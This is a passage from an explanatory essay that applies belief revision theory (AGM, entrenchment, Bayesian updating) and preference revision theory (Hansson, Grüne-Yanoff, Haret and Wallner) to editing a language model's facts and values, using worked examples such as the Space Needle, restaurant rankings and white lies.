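where $K \bot p$ is the set of all remainders. The same definition works for a base. If $\gamma$ picks only $\{u, t\}$, the model gives up the Space Needle's location and nothing else. If $\gamma$ ranks $\{u, t\}$ and $\{s, t\}$ equally, the model keeps only $t$. After accepting $\neg n$ it then believes that $s$ and $u$ are not both true, without knowing which is false.

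Always picking a single remainder avoids giving up more beliefs than necessary, but on a full belief set it has the absurd effect of settling every open question, as *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1991) describes. Suppose the model believes $n$ and has no opinion on whether it rained in Lima this morning. It is then committed to both "$n$ or it rained in Lima" and "$n$ or it did not rain in Lima". Keeping both would bring $n$ back, but a largest possible subset always keeps one of them. Once the model accepts $\neg n$, the sentence it kept implies an answer about the rain in Lima. Taking what several remainders have in common avoids this, and so does working with a base.

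Gärdenfors and Makinson later described the choice through entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent should give them up. If $p < q$ means that $q$ is more entrenched than $p$, then a belief $q$ survives the removal of $p$ when

$$p < (p \vee q)$$

In the Space Needle example, the model keeps $u$ if it would sooner give up $n$ than "$n$ or $u$". "$n$ or $u$" is false only if the Space Needle and Seattle are both outside the United States, which is harder to accept than the claim about the Space Needle alone. "$n$ or $s$" is false if the Space Needle is outside both the United States and Seattle. This is the easiest way for $n$ to be false, so "$n$ or $s$" is no more entrenched than $n$, and the model gives up $s$.

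Rott shows that revising beliefs can mean giving up a firmer belief and keeping a weaker one. Suppose someone believes firmly that it did not rain last night, less firmly that the street is wet, and most firmly that rain would have wet the street. The first belief implies that either the street is dry or it did not rain, so they should hold this at least as firmly as the first. If they learn that it did rain, they should give up this either-or belief and keep the weaker belief that the street is wet, because the rain now supports it.

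The postulates for entrenchment limit the possible orderings. For instance, a belief can never be more entrenched than something it implies. But they don't determine whether $s$, $u$ or $t$ should come last. Most people would give up the Space Needle's location first and the rule about parts and wholes last, which fits the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of belief. We readily revise beliefs at the edge of the web and rarely revise those near the centre, though any belief can be revised. Quine also wanted the revised beliefs to be simple and to fit experience. Rott notes that belief revision theorists have done little with these two requirements.

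Doyle argues that the reasons for keeping beliefs are economic, because beliefs are useful for acting and take resources to acquire. Logic deals with whether beliefs are consistent and inferences are sound, so it cannot supply the ordering of beliefs. In practice, people use several partial orderings at once, preferring beliefs that are more specific, more recent, more probable or from a better authority. These preferences can conflict. One default rule implies that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, while another implies that he was not because he was a Republican, and neither category is more specific than the other. Doyle proves that no general method for combining such partial preferences satisfies all his conditions of rationality.

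### Objections to the AGM standard

AGM also has postulates for contraction, and the most disputed is recovery. It requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything that the agent believed before:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the recovery postulate. A reader comes to believe from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under the postulate, the reader would have to believe in both the son and the daughter again, even though the only evidence for them was the novel.

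Contraction on a belief base does not satisfy recovery, so the relevance postulate prevents needless losses instead. For full belief sets, finding a plausible contraction without recovery remains an open problem. Whether contraction should satisfy recovery matters for an edit that erases a fact and may later restore it. It matters much less for an edit that replaces one fact with another, because, as Rott observes, recovery no longer protects beliefs when contraction is only the first step of the Levi identity.

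A further objection concerns repeated revision, which is important for models that receive thousands of edits. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak for sequences of new information, because they say how beliefs should change but not how the ordering should change with them. They proposed four more postulates. One of them states that if $q$ contradicts $p$, then

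$$(K * p) * q = K * q$$

If an editor moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and later to London, the model should end up as if only the London edit had been made. Under another postulate, the same holds when the second edit implies the first, so moving the tower to Italy and then to Rome should have the same result as moving it straight to Rome.

The four postulates allow an agent to change its ordering as little as possible at each step, but Rott cites a case of Darwiche and Pearl's in which this goes wrong. An agent with no opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and finally that Fred is not a bird. If it changes its ordering as little as possible each time, it forgets that Fred is red. Researchers have proposed many other ways of updating the ordering and disagree widely about which are adequate.

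Closure raises the problem of logical omniscience, since no person or model believes every consequence of its beliefs. Levi replied that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, and that actual agents fall short of their commitments. This makes closure a reasonable standard for judging an edit. A model that puts the Space Needle in London and still describes it as an American landmark falls short of what it is now committed to believing. Closure is less useful as a procedure, because working out all the consequences would never end. Doyle suggests that a practical method might remove only the contradictions that are easy to find, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* asks how much computation a model should spend on coherence when it also has other goals.

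The deepest disagreement is about degrees of belief. In AGM an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. The rival standard is Bayesian updating, which *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* takes as its gold standard and uses to build a test of edits. When an agent learns $e$, the new probability of any claim $x$ is

$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x \wedge e)}{P(e)}$$

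Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the Space Needle being outside the United States because it is not in Seattle, one in 100,000 to Seattle being outside the country, and one in a million to the rule about location failing. If no two of these can be true together, conditioning on the Space Needle being outside the United States changes their probabilities to about 98.9%, 1% and 0.1%. The model can therefore divide its confidence among the three explanations instead of choosing one. But the result depends on the starting probabilities, which serve the same purpose as an entrenchment ordering, and logic does not supply those either.

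Bayesian updating has its own difficulty with the changes that editing requires. The formula divides by $P(e)$, so it fails when the model gives the claim $e$ zero probability. Giving every claim a small positive probability solves this for one edit, but afterward $e$ has probability one and its negation has probability zero, so the formula can never reverse the edit. AGM, by contrast, was designed for giving up beliefs that an agent had treated as certain. The two approaches may be closer than they look, because Hansson has shown that AGM revision by a consistent sentence can be recovered from a probability model that allows infinitely small differences from certainty. Either approach is also hard to apply to a language model, because a model can express uncertainty both in its words and in its next-token probabilities, and it is unclear which an editor should change.

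### Facts with no single correct edit

Even a plain factual edit can leave the right result undetermined. Suppose a model believes that Barack Obama is American, that Justin Trudeau is Canadian, and that each has only one nationality. If it then learns that they are compatriots, it can give up its belief about either man's nationality. Each man led his country's government, so neither belief is clearly less entrenched. Making both men French would give up both beliefs, so it isn't a minimal change to the belief base.

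Partial meet contraction treats this as a tie and gives up both nationalities. The model would then believe that the men share a nationality but have no belief about which one. Doyle objects to this kind of caution because the agent loses two beliefs when it could have kept one. He would let the agent choose any of several acceptable revisions. A Bayesian model would divide its confidence, but *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* finds it unclear what probability the model should give to Trudeau being Canadian. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to the actual one, but that doesn't settle this case either.

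A benchmark that accepted only "Canadian" for Obama would therefore mark some good edits as failures. A fairer benchmark would ask for both men's nationalities and check that the answers match. The problem is common, because learning that something is false rarely reveals what is true instead. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places. The Space Needle edit has the same problem, since $\neg n$ rules out one country and leaves all the others.

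What else an edit should change also depends on the reason for it. Logicians distinguish revision, which corrects a belief about an unchanged world, from updating, which records that the world has changed. Suppose someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If they learn that the object is a book, they should conclude that there is no magazine. If they learn that somebody has just put a book there, they should not, because a magazine may already have been there. The Eiffel Tower edit could be either, since it doesn't specify whether the tower was built in Rome or moved there.

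Minimal change thus places four demands on an edit. The model must accept the new item, its commitments must be consistent afterwards, and it must keep everything that played no part in the conflict. The editor must also state in advance what the model should give up first. The usual triple specifies only the new item. For the Space Needle, an editor could add that the model should give up its belief about the Needle's location before its belief about Seattle's country, and both before the rule about parts and wholes. Without such an order, the AGM postulates permit an edit that moves the whole city of Seattle abroad.

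## Preference revision: what else changes when one preference is reversed

Preferences constrain one another much as beliefs do. Theorists normally require rational preferences to be transitive, so a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese should also prefer Afghan to Chinese. The usual argument is that circular preferences cost money. If the diner held the first two preferences but preferred Chinese to Afghan, they would pay a little for each swap to a better meal and end up with the meal they started with.

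Reversing one preference can therefore make a set of preferences inconsistent, just as moving the Space Needle out of the United States made a set of beliefs inconsistent. In work published in 1995 and 2001, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applied AGM's approach to this problem and asked which revision changes a person's preferences the least.

### Hansson's model

Hansson distinguishes four kinds of change. Revision and contraction work as they do for beliefs. A diner who prefers Afghan food to Chinese might come to prefer Chinese (revision), or merely stop preferring Afghan (contraction). Addition and subtraction change the set of options, as when a restaurant opens or closes. A new option can also change existing preferences. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe someone who prefers fish to soup until she discovers turmeric. She then prefers soup with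 turmeric to any fish, and prefers fish to soup only when there is no turmeric.

An edit that puts loyalty above honesty is a revision in this sense. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) explains how Hansson's model handles such revisions. A preference relation is a set of ordered pairs, in which $\langle A, B\rangle$ ranks $A$ above $B$. A set of these relations represents a person's whole state of preference, and the person holds a preference only if every relation in the set contains it. If one relation ranks $A$ above $B$ and another ranks $B$ above $A$, the person has no settled preference between them.

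To revise, the person looks for the consistent state that contains the new preference and is most similar to the old state. For two relations $R$ and $R'$ over a finite set of options, the distance is the number of pairs that appear in one but not the other:

$$d(R, R') = |R \setminus R'| + |R' \setminus R|$$

Reversing one comparison adds two to the distance because it removes a pair and adds its opposite. In the model, the user can also mark some comparisons as the last to change, much like entrenchment for beliefs.

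### Three restaurants

Grüne-Yanoff applies the model to the diner who ranks Afghan first, Bangladeshi second and Chinese third. After trying the Afghan and Chinese menus, the diner comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three strict rankings include the new preference:

| New ranking, best first | Other comparisons reversed | Distance from the old ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan over Bangladeshi | 4 |
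| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Bangladeshi over Chinese | 4 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | Both of these | 6 |

Minimal change rules out the complete reversal at the bottom of the table, but it gives no reason to choose between the other two rankings. In one, Afghan food has dropped to last place, and in the other, Chinese food has risen to first. The new preference alone doesn't show whether the diner now likes Afghan food less or Chinese food more.

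### How many other comparisons must change

A general rule lies behind the restaurant example. Suppose a complete strict ranking places $x$ above $y$ with $m$ items between them, and an edit puts $y$ above $x$. Write $\succ$ for "is better than" and take any item $z$ from between the two. Before the edit,

$$x \succ z \quad \text{and} \quad z \succ y$$

For any item $z$ ranked between $x$ and $y$, keeping both $x \succ z$ and $z \succ y$ after the edit would imply $x \succ y$ by transitivity. This contradicts the edited preference, so at least one of the two comparisons must change. Each of the $m$ items between $x$ and $y$ has a separate pair of comparisons, so the edit requires at least $m$ changes in addition to the one the editor asked for.

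Moving $x$ directly below $y$ achieves this minimum. It makes $x$ lose to $y$ and to the $m$ items that were between them, and no other comparison changes. Moving $y$ directly above $x$ changes the same number of comparisons. So does moving $x$ down past the first few of those items and $y$ up past the rest, so that $y$ ends directly above $x$. In total, $m + 1$ rankings achieve the minimum.

Grüne-Yanoff mentions a lunch menu with 23 items, which makes 253 pairwise comparisons. Reversing the preference between two randomly chosen items forces at least seven other comparisons to change on average, and reversing it between the best and worst items forces at least 21. Only 22 of the 253 pairs are adjacent in the ranking and can be reversed without changing any other comparison.

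Strict behavioural locality, where reversing one preference changes no others, is impossible for a complete, transitive ranking unless the two items are adjacent. Suppose a model ranks honesty above kindness and kindness above loyalty, and an editor wants loyalty above honesty. The edited model must either rank kindness above honesty or rank loyalty above kindness. The edit therefore has a ripple effect, but it doesn't determine which of these preferences change.

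A fair test of such an edit must therefore accept more than one answer, as with the nationalities of Obama and Trudeau. The test could count the comparisons that changed and measure how far that count exceeds $m$.

### Fewer opinions, fewer forced changes

The minimum depends on how many items the person ranks between $x$ and $y$. Someone with no opinion about how $z$ compares with $x$ or $y$ has no such comparison to give up.

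Grüne-Yanoff illustrates this with two people who both prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$. Only the second also has an explicit preference for $A$ over $C$. To allow for the first person, Grüne-Yanoff replaces transitivity with a weaker rule that forbids only circles of preference. Both people then come to prefer $C$ to $B$, which requires no other change. When they next come to prefer $B$ to $A$, the first can keep preferring $C$ to $B$. The second now prefers $A$ to $C$ and $C$ to $B$, so preferring $B$ to $A$ would create a circle unless they also change one of those two preferences.

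Gaps in a person's preferences can also reduce the number of forced changes even when those preferences are fully transitive. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan study preferences that are transitive but may be incomplete. They prove that the smallest change that removes a preference for $x$ over $y$ gives up exactly $m + 1$ preferences, including that one, where $m$ is the number of items the person ranks between the two. In their example, Alice prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to bananas, but then learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. Before she can add this preference consistently, she has to give up her preference for apples over bananas and two others. She could, for instance, stop preferring apples to pears and to oranges. If she had never compared pears or oranges with apples or bananas, she would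 have had to give up only her preference for apples over bananas.

Their result also shows that erasing a preference disturbs as many comparisons as reversing it. An editor who wants a model to stop ranking honesty above loyalty, without ranking loyalty higher, must still change comparisons involving every value the model ranks between the two.

### Choosing between equally small changes

Several revisions can be equally small, so a person needs a way to choose among them. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) proposes also ranking the comparisons themselves. It starts from a complete strict ranking and treats only comparisons between neighbours as explicit. In the ranking (1, 2, 3, 4), where 1 is the best, these are 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 4. The others, such as 1 over 3, follow by transitivity.

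Suppose the new preference is "3 over 1". The agent most wants to keep 1 over 2, and cares less, and equally, about 2 over 3 and 3 over 4. The procedure then works as follows:

1. It starts with 3 over 1 and adds every old comparison that plays no part in the conflict. Items 1, 2 and 3 are now in dispute, but all three still rank above 4.
2. It tries to add 1 over 2, the comparison the agent most wants to keep. This creates no circle, so the ranking becomes (3, 1, 2, 4).
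3. It moves on to the comparisons the agent cares less about. The ranking already includes 3 over 4. Adding 2 over 3 would create a circle with 3 over 1 and 1 over 2, so the procedure leaves it out.

The result reverses the preference for 1 over 3, as required, and also the preference for 2 over 3. No smaller change was possible, because one item lay between 1 and 3. If the agent had cared more about ranking 2 over 3 than about ranking 1 over 2, the result would have been (2, 3, 1, 4). If the agent had cared about both equally, the procedure would have dropped both preferences, leaving the agent with no opinion on how 2 compares with 1 or 3. Partial meet contraction treats ties between beliefs in the same cautious way.

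Haret and Wallner's procedure doesn't always produce the smallest change by Hansson's measure. Suppose the new preference is "4 over 1" and the agent cares least about 2 over 3. The procedure keeps 1 over 2 and 3 over 4, which gives (3, 4, 1, 2). The agent gives up only one explicit comparison, but four of the six comparisons in the full ranking are reversed. Moving item 1 to the bottom would reverse only three. As with beliefs, which revision is minimal therefore depends on whether derived preferences count.

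To show that the second ranking is more than a convenient device, Haret and Wallner state four postulates that don't mention it:

- The new ranking must be consistent and contain the new preference. Everything else in it must come from the old explicit comparisons, or follow from them and the new preference.
- The agent must keep every comparison that plays no part in the conflict.
- The last two postulates, which resemble further AGM postulates, together require stable choices. If the agent keeps 1 over 2 in preference to 2 over 3 when it accepts "4 over 1", it should do the same when it accepts "4 over 1" and "3 over 4" together.

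Haret and Wallner prove that their procedure satisfies these postulates whatever the second ranking is. They also prove that any revision method that satisfies the postulates gives the same results as their procedure would with some ranking of the explicit comparisons. So an agent that revises its preferences coherently, in this sense, acts as if it had preferences among them.

The proofs need a restriction on the postulates about stable choices. Suppose an agent that accepts "4 over 1" keeps 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, and gives up its least valued preference, 3 over 4. If it must also accept "3 over 1", it can't keep both 1 over 2 and 2 over 3. If it drops 2 over 3, it can keep 3 over 4 after all. The postulates apply only when the additional preference doesn't interfere in this way, a condition that Haret and Wallner call coordination.

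The theorems do not determine the second ranking. Haret and Wallner aim to make choices coherent, without prescribing which choice is right. The usual training data for models don't supply the ranking either. A pair of answers in which the better one puts loyalty before honesty specifies the new preference but, like a factual triple, doesn't specify which old ones to give up first.

Ties cause a further problem for repeated edits. The procedure needs a complete ranking as input, but with ties it can produce an incomplete one. Haret and Wallner leave open how to revise that result again.

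### Removing several preferences at once

Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that removes a single preference with as few other changes as possible, in time proportional to the number of options. Removing several preferences is harder, because the best way to remove one can depend on which others must also be removed.

Suppose the diner with the original ranking should stop preferring Afghan food to Chinese, and then stop preferring it to Bangladeshi. Removing Afghan over Chinese also requires removing either Afghan over Bangladeshi or Bangladeshi over Chinese, because together they imply it. The algorithm removes Bangladeshi over Chinese. Once Afghan over Bangladeshi is removed too, the diner has lost all three preferences. Removing Afghan over Bangladeshi in the first step would have completed both tasks with two losses and kept Bangladeshi over Chinese.

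Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change for a whole set of preferences is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses an equivalent problem of cutting the fewest links in a network to disconnect certain pairs of points. The problem becomes easy again when the preferences fall into groups that share no options, because the order of removal then makes no difference.

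A developer who corrects a model's preferences one by one may therefore change more than necessary, even if each correction is as small as possible. Finding the smallest change that makes all the corrections together may take too long when there are many related ones.

### Degrees of desirability

Hansson's model records only which option a person prefers, not by how much. The main alternative comes from Bayesian decision theory. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007), an agent assigns a probability and a desirability to every proposition, such as "we eat Chinese tonight". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true.

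Let $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ be possibilities of which exactly one is true, and suppose that an experience changes their probabilities or desirabilities. The new desirability of any proposition $X$ is then

$$w(X) = \sum_i \big[v(XA_i) + w(A_i) - v(A_i)\big]\, q(A_i \mid X)$$

Here $v$ stands for the old desirabilities, $w$ for the new ones and $q$ for the new probabilities, while $XA_i$ means that $X$ and $A_i$ are both true. If only tastes change, the old probabilities $p$ still apply. Since the old desirability of $X$ was the average of the terms $v(XA_i)$, the formula simplifies to the version that Grüne-Yanoff takes from Bradley's *Preference kinematics* (2009):

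$$w(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \big[w(A_i) - v(A_i)\big]\, p(A_i \mid X)$$

When the appeal of some things changes, each proposition gains or loses desirability according to how likely it makes those things. Suppose the diner's liking for Chinese food rises by ten points and no other taste changes. An evening in the old town has a 70% chance of ending in a Chinese restaurant, so it gains seven points. An evening near the station has a 20% chance, so it gains two. If the station had been ahead by three points, the old town now leads by two. The diner's preference between the two evenings has reversed, although nobody asked for that change, and the formula gives the exact size of this side effect.

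Bradley's formula also relies on a kind of locality, because it applies only if preferences conditional on each $A_i$ stay the same. A diner who comes to like Chinese food more may change many plans, but if tonight's meal is Chinese, they should still prefer the same dish as before. Bradley proves that the formula must hold when these conditional preferences are stable and the agent meets the theory's other rationality conditions. Bradley accepts that conditional preferences are not always stable. For example, someone who learns what heavy drinking does by drinking heavily may find that their other attitudes have changed too.

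Grüne-Yanoff objects that the model doesn't determine how the ranking of the restaurants themselves changes. Its formula passes changes in taste from the restaurants on to other things, but for Bangladeshi food it only sets the new desirability equal to itself. Someone must first assign new desirabilities to all three restaurants, and any assignment that puts Chinese above Afghan is acceptable. All three rankings in the table meet that condition, including the complete reversal.

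To repair this, Grüne-Yanoff tries adding a measure of similarity to the Bayesian model. One measure counts the options whose desirability changes, which gives the three rankings distances of 1, 1 and 2, in agreement with Hansson. Another adds up how far the desirabilities move, which makes all three equally distant from the old ranking.

With four options, both measures differ from Hansson's. Under the first measure, moving the best option to last place is one of the smallest changes because only one option moves, even though three comparisons reverse. Under the second, swapping the first and third options is one of the smallest changes, though this also reverses three comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count comparisons because how hard it is to change one's preferences depends on how many judgements one has to give up.

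That argument is weaker for a system that stores scores and derives its choices from them, as Ji's small model did when it weighed promises against numbers of people. In such a system, changing one score is a single operation, however many comparisons it reverses. But users see the choices, so the number of reversed comparisons is still the better measure of behavioural locality. Grüne-Yanoff also acknowledges that the Bayesian model contains useful information about the strength of preferences and their connection with beliefs, which Hansson's model lacks.

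### Preferences that change because beliefs do

A preference can reverse when only a belief has changed. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, give the example of someone who wants to eat a plate of sushi, learns that the fish is old and no longer wants it. Throughout, this person ranks eating fresh sushi first, not eating second and eating old sushi last. But whether they prefer eating to not eating depends on how they rank the most plausible situation of each kind, and the most plausible way of eating the sushi now involves old fish.

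An edit to a model's facts can also change its recommendations. If an editor teaches a model that a medicine damages the liver, the model should recommend it less often, which is a ripple effect of the factual edit. To check whether the model's values have changed too, one can ask it questions that stipulate the facts, such as whether the medicine would be a good choice if it were safe. The answers should be the same before and after the edit.

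Lang and van der Torre show that even news an agent already expected can reverse a preference, depending on how the agent revises its beliefs. Their formal counterexample fits someone who would rather not water their plants but does so to keep them alive. This person expects to water the plants and expects them to survive. If the person then learns that the plants will survive, and revises by treating every situation in which the plants survive as more plausible than any in which they die, the person will stop wanting to water them.

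Hansson's model can't represent such cases because, as Cadilhac and colleagues point out, it leaves out the interaction between beliefs and preferences. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) examines the opposite extreme, the economic hypothesis that tastes are fixed and the same for everyone. On that view, every apparent change of taste must have another explanation, such as new information. Cadilhac and colleagues describe an apparent counterexample, a smoker who gives up cigarettes for the sake of a healthy and peaceful life but still craves them. Months later the craving has turned into distaste, although the smoker has learned nothing new.

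### When the smallest change is the wrong one

Grüne-Yanoff defends minimal change with a principle of conservatism. A person who prefers $A$ to $B$ is justified in keeping that preference as long as it is consistent with their other preferences and they have no reasons against it that are at least as good as the reasons for it.

The main argument for the principle is that changing preferences takes effort. It is hard to work out which preferences must change, and harder to live by the new ones, since appetites and addictions often outlast a decision to give them up. Old preferences also preserve the results of past reasoning, even when the person has forgotten the reasons. People need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves. Developers have a similar interest in stability, because any comparison that changes may affect behaviour they have already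 tested and would have to test again.

The exception for defeated preferences limits what one can learn from counting. Grüne-Yanoff imagines that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve very similar food. If the diner comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan, that is also a reason to prefer it to Bangladeshi. The ranking Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan would be a mistake because it puts a very different restaurant between two similar ones, even though no other ranking that includes the new preference is closer to the old one. Hansson's model has no easy way to express this link. It can protect particular comparisons, but it can't express a condition such as "if Afghan over Bangladeshi changes, Bangladeshi over Chinese must change too".

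Grüne-Yanoff concludes that the complete reversal, with Chinese first and Afghan last, is the most coherent result. The example doesn't quite support this, because the ranking Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi also puts Chinese above the two similar restaurants and is one of the two smallest changes. The shared chef is therefore a reason to prefer this ranking to the other smallest change, but it doesn't rule out both.

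Suppose instead that the diner ranked the restaurants from spiciest to mildest, with Afghan first and Chinese last, but now has a weak stomach and wants mild food. All three comparisons should reverse, and either of the smallest changes would produce a ranking that fits neither the old reason nor the new one. An editor who knew only that the diner now prefers Chinese to Afghan couldn't tell whether the reason was a weak stomach or a bad Afghan meal.

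Dietrich and List (2011) build such reasons into their model of preference change, in which a person's preferences depend on which features of the options currently motivate that person. When different features become motivating, the preferences change. The diner with the weak stomach is now motivated by mildness instead of spiciness. By Hansson's measure this is the largest possible revision of preferences over three options, but it results from a single change in what the diner cares about.

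## Whether values depend on one another

The diner with the weak stomach reversed three preferences because one thing they cared about changed. How far an edit to a value should spread therefore depends on what the value is based on, and philosophers disagree about that. Some hold that a person's most basic values are independent, so any one could change by itself. Others hold that values support or modify one another, so changing one gives a reason to reconsider others.

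A model committed to honesty might advise a user not to tell her grandmother that she loves a scarf her grandmother knitted for her if she dislikes it. Suppose an editor wants the model to permit white lies, meaning small untruths that spare someone's feelings. The dispute is about what else should change, such as the model's views on flattering a colleague, comforting a patient with a false prognosis or breaking a promise.

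### The Humean case for independence

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that beliefs represent the world and can be true or false, but that desires represent nothing and so can't be false or contradict a fact. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated a similar difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake in shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

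Followers of Hume can use this difference to argue that values are independent. True beliefs all describe the same world, so they must be compatible, and someone who changes one belief may have to change others. Basic desires don't describe anything. Wanting people to know the truth neither entails nor excludes wanting them to be happy or wanting promises kept. Any of these desires could therefore grow or disappear while the others stayed the same, without making the set less rational.

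If values don't depend on one another the way facts do, they should be easier to edit locally. An edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome must also change the tower's country to Italy, but an edit that makes the model care less about honesty doesn't have to make it care less about fairness.

The independence applies to basic desires, not to the choices that result from them. If honesty counts for less, kindness or loyalty will outweigh it in some cases where they didn't before. Ji could change the weight of a promise without changing the weight of a pledge, but this still changed how the two compared. A Humean would say that the two values were independent but that preferences between them depended on the weights of both.

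The argument is also limited because it shows only that changing one desire alone involves no contradiction. The desires of a particular person or model may still be causally connected. Hume traced much of our moral approval to a common source, sympathy with the people an action affects. If kindness and honesty both grew out of sympathy, weakening sympathy would weaken both, even though neither entails the other. To change one value without affecting others, an editor needs them to be causally as well as logically independent, and only observation can establish causal independence.

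### Final and instrumental values

The Humean argument covers only final values, which are the things an agent cares about for their own sake. An agent cares about an instrumental value because of what it leads to, so that value depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a model objects to lying only because it cares about trust and believes that every lie damages trust. If it learns that white lies about presents don't damage trust, it should stop objecting to them, even though its final values haven't changed. It should also stop objecting to any other lies it now believes don't damage trust.

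In this case the editor could change the verdict by editing a fact, the model's belief that white lies damage trust. If the editor changed the verdict directly, the model would still care about trust and believe that white lies damage it, but would see nothing wrong with them. Philosophers usually treat this as a failure of instrumental rationality, because the model would be ignoring what it believes its own goal requires.

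The editor could test which kind of value a model has by describing a case without the usual consequences, such as a lie to a stranger who will never discover it or meet anyone involved again. If the model still objects, it seems to care about honesty for its own sake. Many people value honesty both for its own sake and for its consequences. If the model does too, the new belief about trust should weaken its objection to white lies but not remove it.

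### Reflective equilibrium

The main alternative to the Humean picture started as an account of logic. Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other. We correct a rule when it leads to conclusions we can't accept, and we give up an inference when it breaks a rule we would rather keep. John Rawls applied the idea to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with judgements about cases and with principles that might explain them, then adjust both until they reach what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, where the two fit.

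The scarf example shows how an edit would spread on this view. The verdict that the user may say she loves the scarf conflicts with the principle that one should never deceive people. The model could keep the verdict by adding an exception for lies that spare someone's feelings. But that exception would also permit giving a false prognosis to a patient who has to choose a treatment. If the model can't accept that, it must narrow the exception, perhaps to cases where the other person has no decision that depends on the truth. The narrower exception would still permit insincere praise for a retired neighbour's paintings, so the model should accept that too or revise the principle again.

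Reflective equilibrium requires more than consistency. A model that condemned every lie except those about scarves would not contradict itself, but it would have no principle to explain why scarves are special. The smallest consistent change is therefore often too small to reach equilibrium. Someone seeking equilibrium may also reject the edit because they find the principle of honesty more credible than the verdict on the scarf, whereas AGM's success postulate requires the agent to accept the new item.

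Richard Brandt objected that making moral judgements coherent doesn't make them credible if they weren't credible to begin with. A more important limitation for editing is that reflective equilibrium describes how people ought to reason about their commitments, and a model may hold commitments that it has never made consistent with one another. A Humean can add that wanting one's values to fit general principles is itself a desire, which some agents may lack. In such an agent, the verdict on scarves could change without any change to its other values.

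### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy's holism concerns how considerations combine within a single case. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Borrowing a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Promising to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if someone forced you to promise. A statement's falsity counts against making it to a friend who wants advice, but may not count at all in a game of bluff.

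The opposing view, atomism, holds that a consideration always counts in the same direction and with the same force, though others can outweigh it. The difference affects how precisely one can edit a value. Let $L$ be 1 if a statement is a lie and 0 if not, and let $S$ be 1 if it spares someone's feelings and 0 if not. An atomist might score the statement as

$$V = -5L + 2S$$

and permit it if the score is positive. A white lie scores −3. To permit it, the editor could reduce the penalty for lying from 5 to 1, but then a lie that brought any other benefit worth 2 would become acceptable too. A holist can add a term for the combination:

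$$V = -5L + 2S + 4LS$$

A white lie now scores 1, while a lie that spares nobody's feelings still scores −5. Holism thus allows a narrower edit than atomism does, if the editor knows which combination to change. But the new term also permits the comforting lie to the patient, so the editor would need another term for cases in which someone relies on the statement, and may have to keep adding terms indefinitely.

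An atomist could reply that the formula describes the wrong consideration. Perhaps betraying someone's reliance on the truth always counts against an action, and a polite lie about a scarf barely does that. Fixed weights might then be enough. The disagreement is hard to settle because, when a reason seems to vary between cases, an atomist can often find a constant one by describing it more fully.

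Holism doesn't imply that every moral judgement depends on every other. Dancy concludes from holism that morality does not depend on general principles, which removes one way an edit could spread. If no principle connects the scarf and patient cases, changing the verdict on one doesn't require changing the other. Dancy still allows that one case can be informative about another, because it shows how a consideration can work when certain others are present.

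### Removing a verdict that follows from a rule

Lawyers face a more exact version of the problem when they want to repeal something that a legal code implies but never states. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) studied such repeals in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AGM theory of belief revision grew partly out of this work, but people who apply it to norms have had to modify it extensively.

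*Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a legal code that makes Brasília the capital of Brazil and requires the federal administration to be in the capital. Together, these rules imply that the administration must be in Brasília. If a new rule places it in Rio de Janeiro, a legislator can't resolve the conflict by deleting the Brasília requirement, because the code never states it separately. The legislator has to remove at least one of the two old rules, and the new rule doesn't determine which.

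A moral verdict often follows from a rule and a fact in the same way. Suppose a model holds that promises must be kept and that Nora promised to help her neighbour move on Saturday. It concludes that Nora must help. An editor who wants to remove this verdict, perhaps because Nora has fallen ill, has at least four options:

| Change | What the model then holds | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the rule | Nora promised, but promises do not bind. | Every verdict that rests only on a promise |
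| Add an exception | Promises bind unless the person is ill. | Verdicts on other people who fall ill |
| Deny the fact | Promises bind, but Nora made none. | Answers about what Nora said and whether she owes an apology |
| Narrow the concept | Nora's words did not amount to a promise. | Verdicts on everyone who used similar words |

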